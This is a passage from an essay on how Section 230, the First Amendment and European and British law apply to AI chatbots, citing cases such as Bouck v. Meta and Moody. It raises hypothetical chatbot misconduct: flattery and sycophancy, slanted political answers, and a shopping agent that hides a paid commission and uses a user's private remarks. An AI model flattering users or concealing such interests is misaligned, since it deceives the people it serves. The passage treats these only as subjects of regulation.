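Joshi's lawyers also argue that OpenAI can't rely on Section 230 because ChatGPT writes its own answers, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Under this rule, someone libeled in a Facebook post can sue the author but not Meta.

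Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. That description fits a company whose model writes "bold and well thought out". At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not protect AI chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

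A company could reply that a language model only rearranges other people's words from its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites law professor Eugene Volokh's response that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, yet can still be liable for libel. Another part of Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, but it assumes they are moderating someone else's content.

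Two decisions by the same federal judge on one day in March 2026 show where Section 230 immunity may end. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) explains that both concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the text and images, and the judge held that Section 230 did not protect that contribution. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the investors alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements the fraudsters wrote, and Section 230 barred the claim.

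The judge still dismissed the *Bouck* investors' suit in June, because a federal law on securities litigation barred their state claims if Meta had helped to make the false statements. Getting past Section 230 removes only one defence, and the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

Platforms may keep their immunity for some uses of AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a court held that a site did not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. The operator of a shopping agent might also be protected for the wording of a brand's own advertisement if the agent only displays it, but would have a weak claim to protection for a sentence the agent generated about how the customer will look in wedding photographs.

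The two defences also conflict, because a company has to say that the chatbot's words are its own to invoke the First Amendment as a speaker, but that they are someone else's to invoke Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech under *Moody*, and that Section 230 therefore did not cover them. Goldman notes that arguing from listeners' rights lets a company avoid saying who the speaker is. Character Technologies argued from its users' rights in *Garcia* and did not plead Section 230, according to Fortune (2025).

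Senator Josh Hawley has proposed a law stating that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Most legal claims over chatbot flattery probably don't need such a law.

### The voter and the shopping agent

Suppose the company behind the voter's chatbot openly preferred one candidate and trained the model to emphasise the other's failures. A newspaper may favour a candidate in its coverage in the same way. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody*, the Court added that a state may not interfere with private speech simply to achieve a better balance of ideas. A law requiring chatbots to treat both candidates equally would be open to challenge under both decisions.

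Another practical reason to be wary of such laws is that the officials who enforce them belong to political parties. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with deceptive-practices claims because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Experts consulted for Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* thought the companies had a strong legal defense under *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech the officials dislike. FIRE proposes requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content, so that users can see when the government has tried to influence an answer.

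Lawmakers can do more if a campaign paid for the slant. *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend money on elections, also upheld rules requiring political advertisers to identify themselves. A similar rule could require a chatbot to disclose that a campaign had sponsored an answer. It would not address a slant that the company behind the chatbot chose itself or that arose by accident in training.

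The shopping agent's recommendation is commercial speech because it proposes a sale, and hiding the commission makes it misleading. A state law can therefore forbid the concealment without having to pass strict scrutiny. It can also require the operator to disclose the payment beside the recommendation, since this involves nobody's political views and does shoppers no harm.

Stopping the agent from using what she said about her skin is somewhat harder. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing but let others use them. A privacy rule aimed only at advertisers could fail for the same reason. It would be safer to bar companies from using private remarks for any purpose the user hasn't agreed to.

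Flattery falls between these cases. A company's advertisement for its assistant is commercial speech, but the assistant's answer is the product, and the First Amendment fully protects books and films even when they are sold. The bakery owner would therefore do better to challenge an advertisement claiming that the assistant gives expert business advice than to ask for a law against praise.

### Safer ways to write a rule

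Disclosure rules are among the safest if they cover plain facts, such as that the user is talking to a machine or that a brand pays for sales. They become risky when the required message is disputed. Colorado tried to make social media companies tell minors how using their platforms affects health, but in November 2025 a federal judge blocked the rule because it would probably fail strict scrutiny, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025).

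A compulsory warning that "this assistant may harm your judgement" would face the same challenge. A requirement to publish a score on a standard sycophancy test would be easier to defend, since a score is a fact. But a company could object to the choice of test, because different tests can rank the same model very differently.

States have more freedom to protect minors, within limits. In the video-game case, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed", as quoted in MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others*. Courts have recently been more receptive to age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to check visitors' ages, applying only intermediate scrutiny. Two months later it let Mississippi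 enforce age checks and parental consent for social media while a lawsuit continued, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) mentions.

The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) concludes that legislatures have a strong constitutional basis for age checks, parental controls and disclosure rules for chatbots. It points out that a chatbot, unlike a library, can encourage a child to fall in love with it and to hide this from their parents. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but *Paxton* concerned sexual material that states could already keep from children, and ordinary chatbot conversation is not in that category.

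### Europe and Britain

European law also protects free expression, including the right to receive information, but it lets governments weigh free expression against other interests more openly. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting health or other people's rights, and be necessary in a democratic society. Courts mainly ask whether the restriction is proportionate. A manipulation ban that requires significant harm, like the one in the EU's AI Act, is much easier to defend under this test than under strict scrutiny.

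Political speech gets the strongest protection in Europe too, but European governments can restrict it more than the US government can. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The EU's counterpart to Section 230 protects companies that host information provided by their users, so it fits a chatbot's own sentences as poorly as Section 230 does.

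Britain shows that a rule on lawful harm can fail even in a country without a First Amendment. The Online Safety Bill that the government introduced in March 2022 included duties about content that was "legal but harmful" to adults, such as some material on self-harm and eating disorders. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risks and state in their terms how they treated each kind of content, though they could have chosen to allow it. Critics argued that cautious companies would delete lawful speech anyway, because nobody could say exactly what counted as harmful.

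In November 2022 the government removed these duties for adults but kept the protections for children. In their place, it required the largest platforms to enforce their own terms consistently and to give adults tools for filtering some kinds of content. The bill Parliament passed in September 2023 dealt mainly with what users post and what search engines find, so a private conversation with a chatbot could fall outside it.

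The replacement duties would suit sycophancy better than the original ones, because no official would have to decide which praise was harmful. A regulator could hold a developer to its published promise of candour, and users could choose between a candid mode and an encouraging one.
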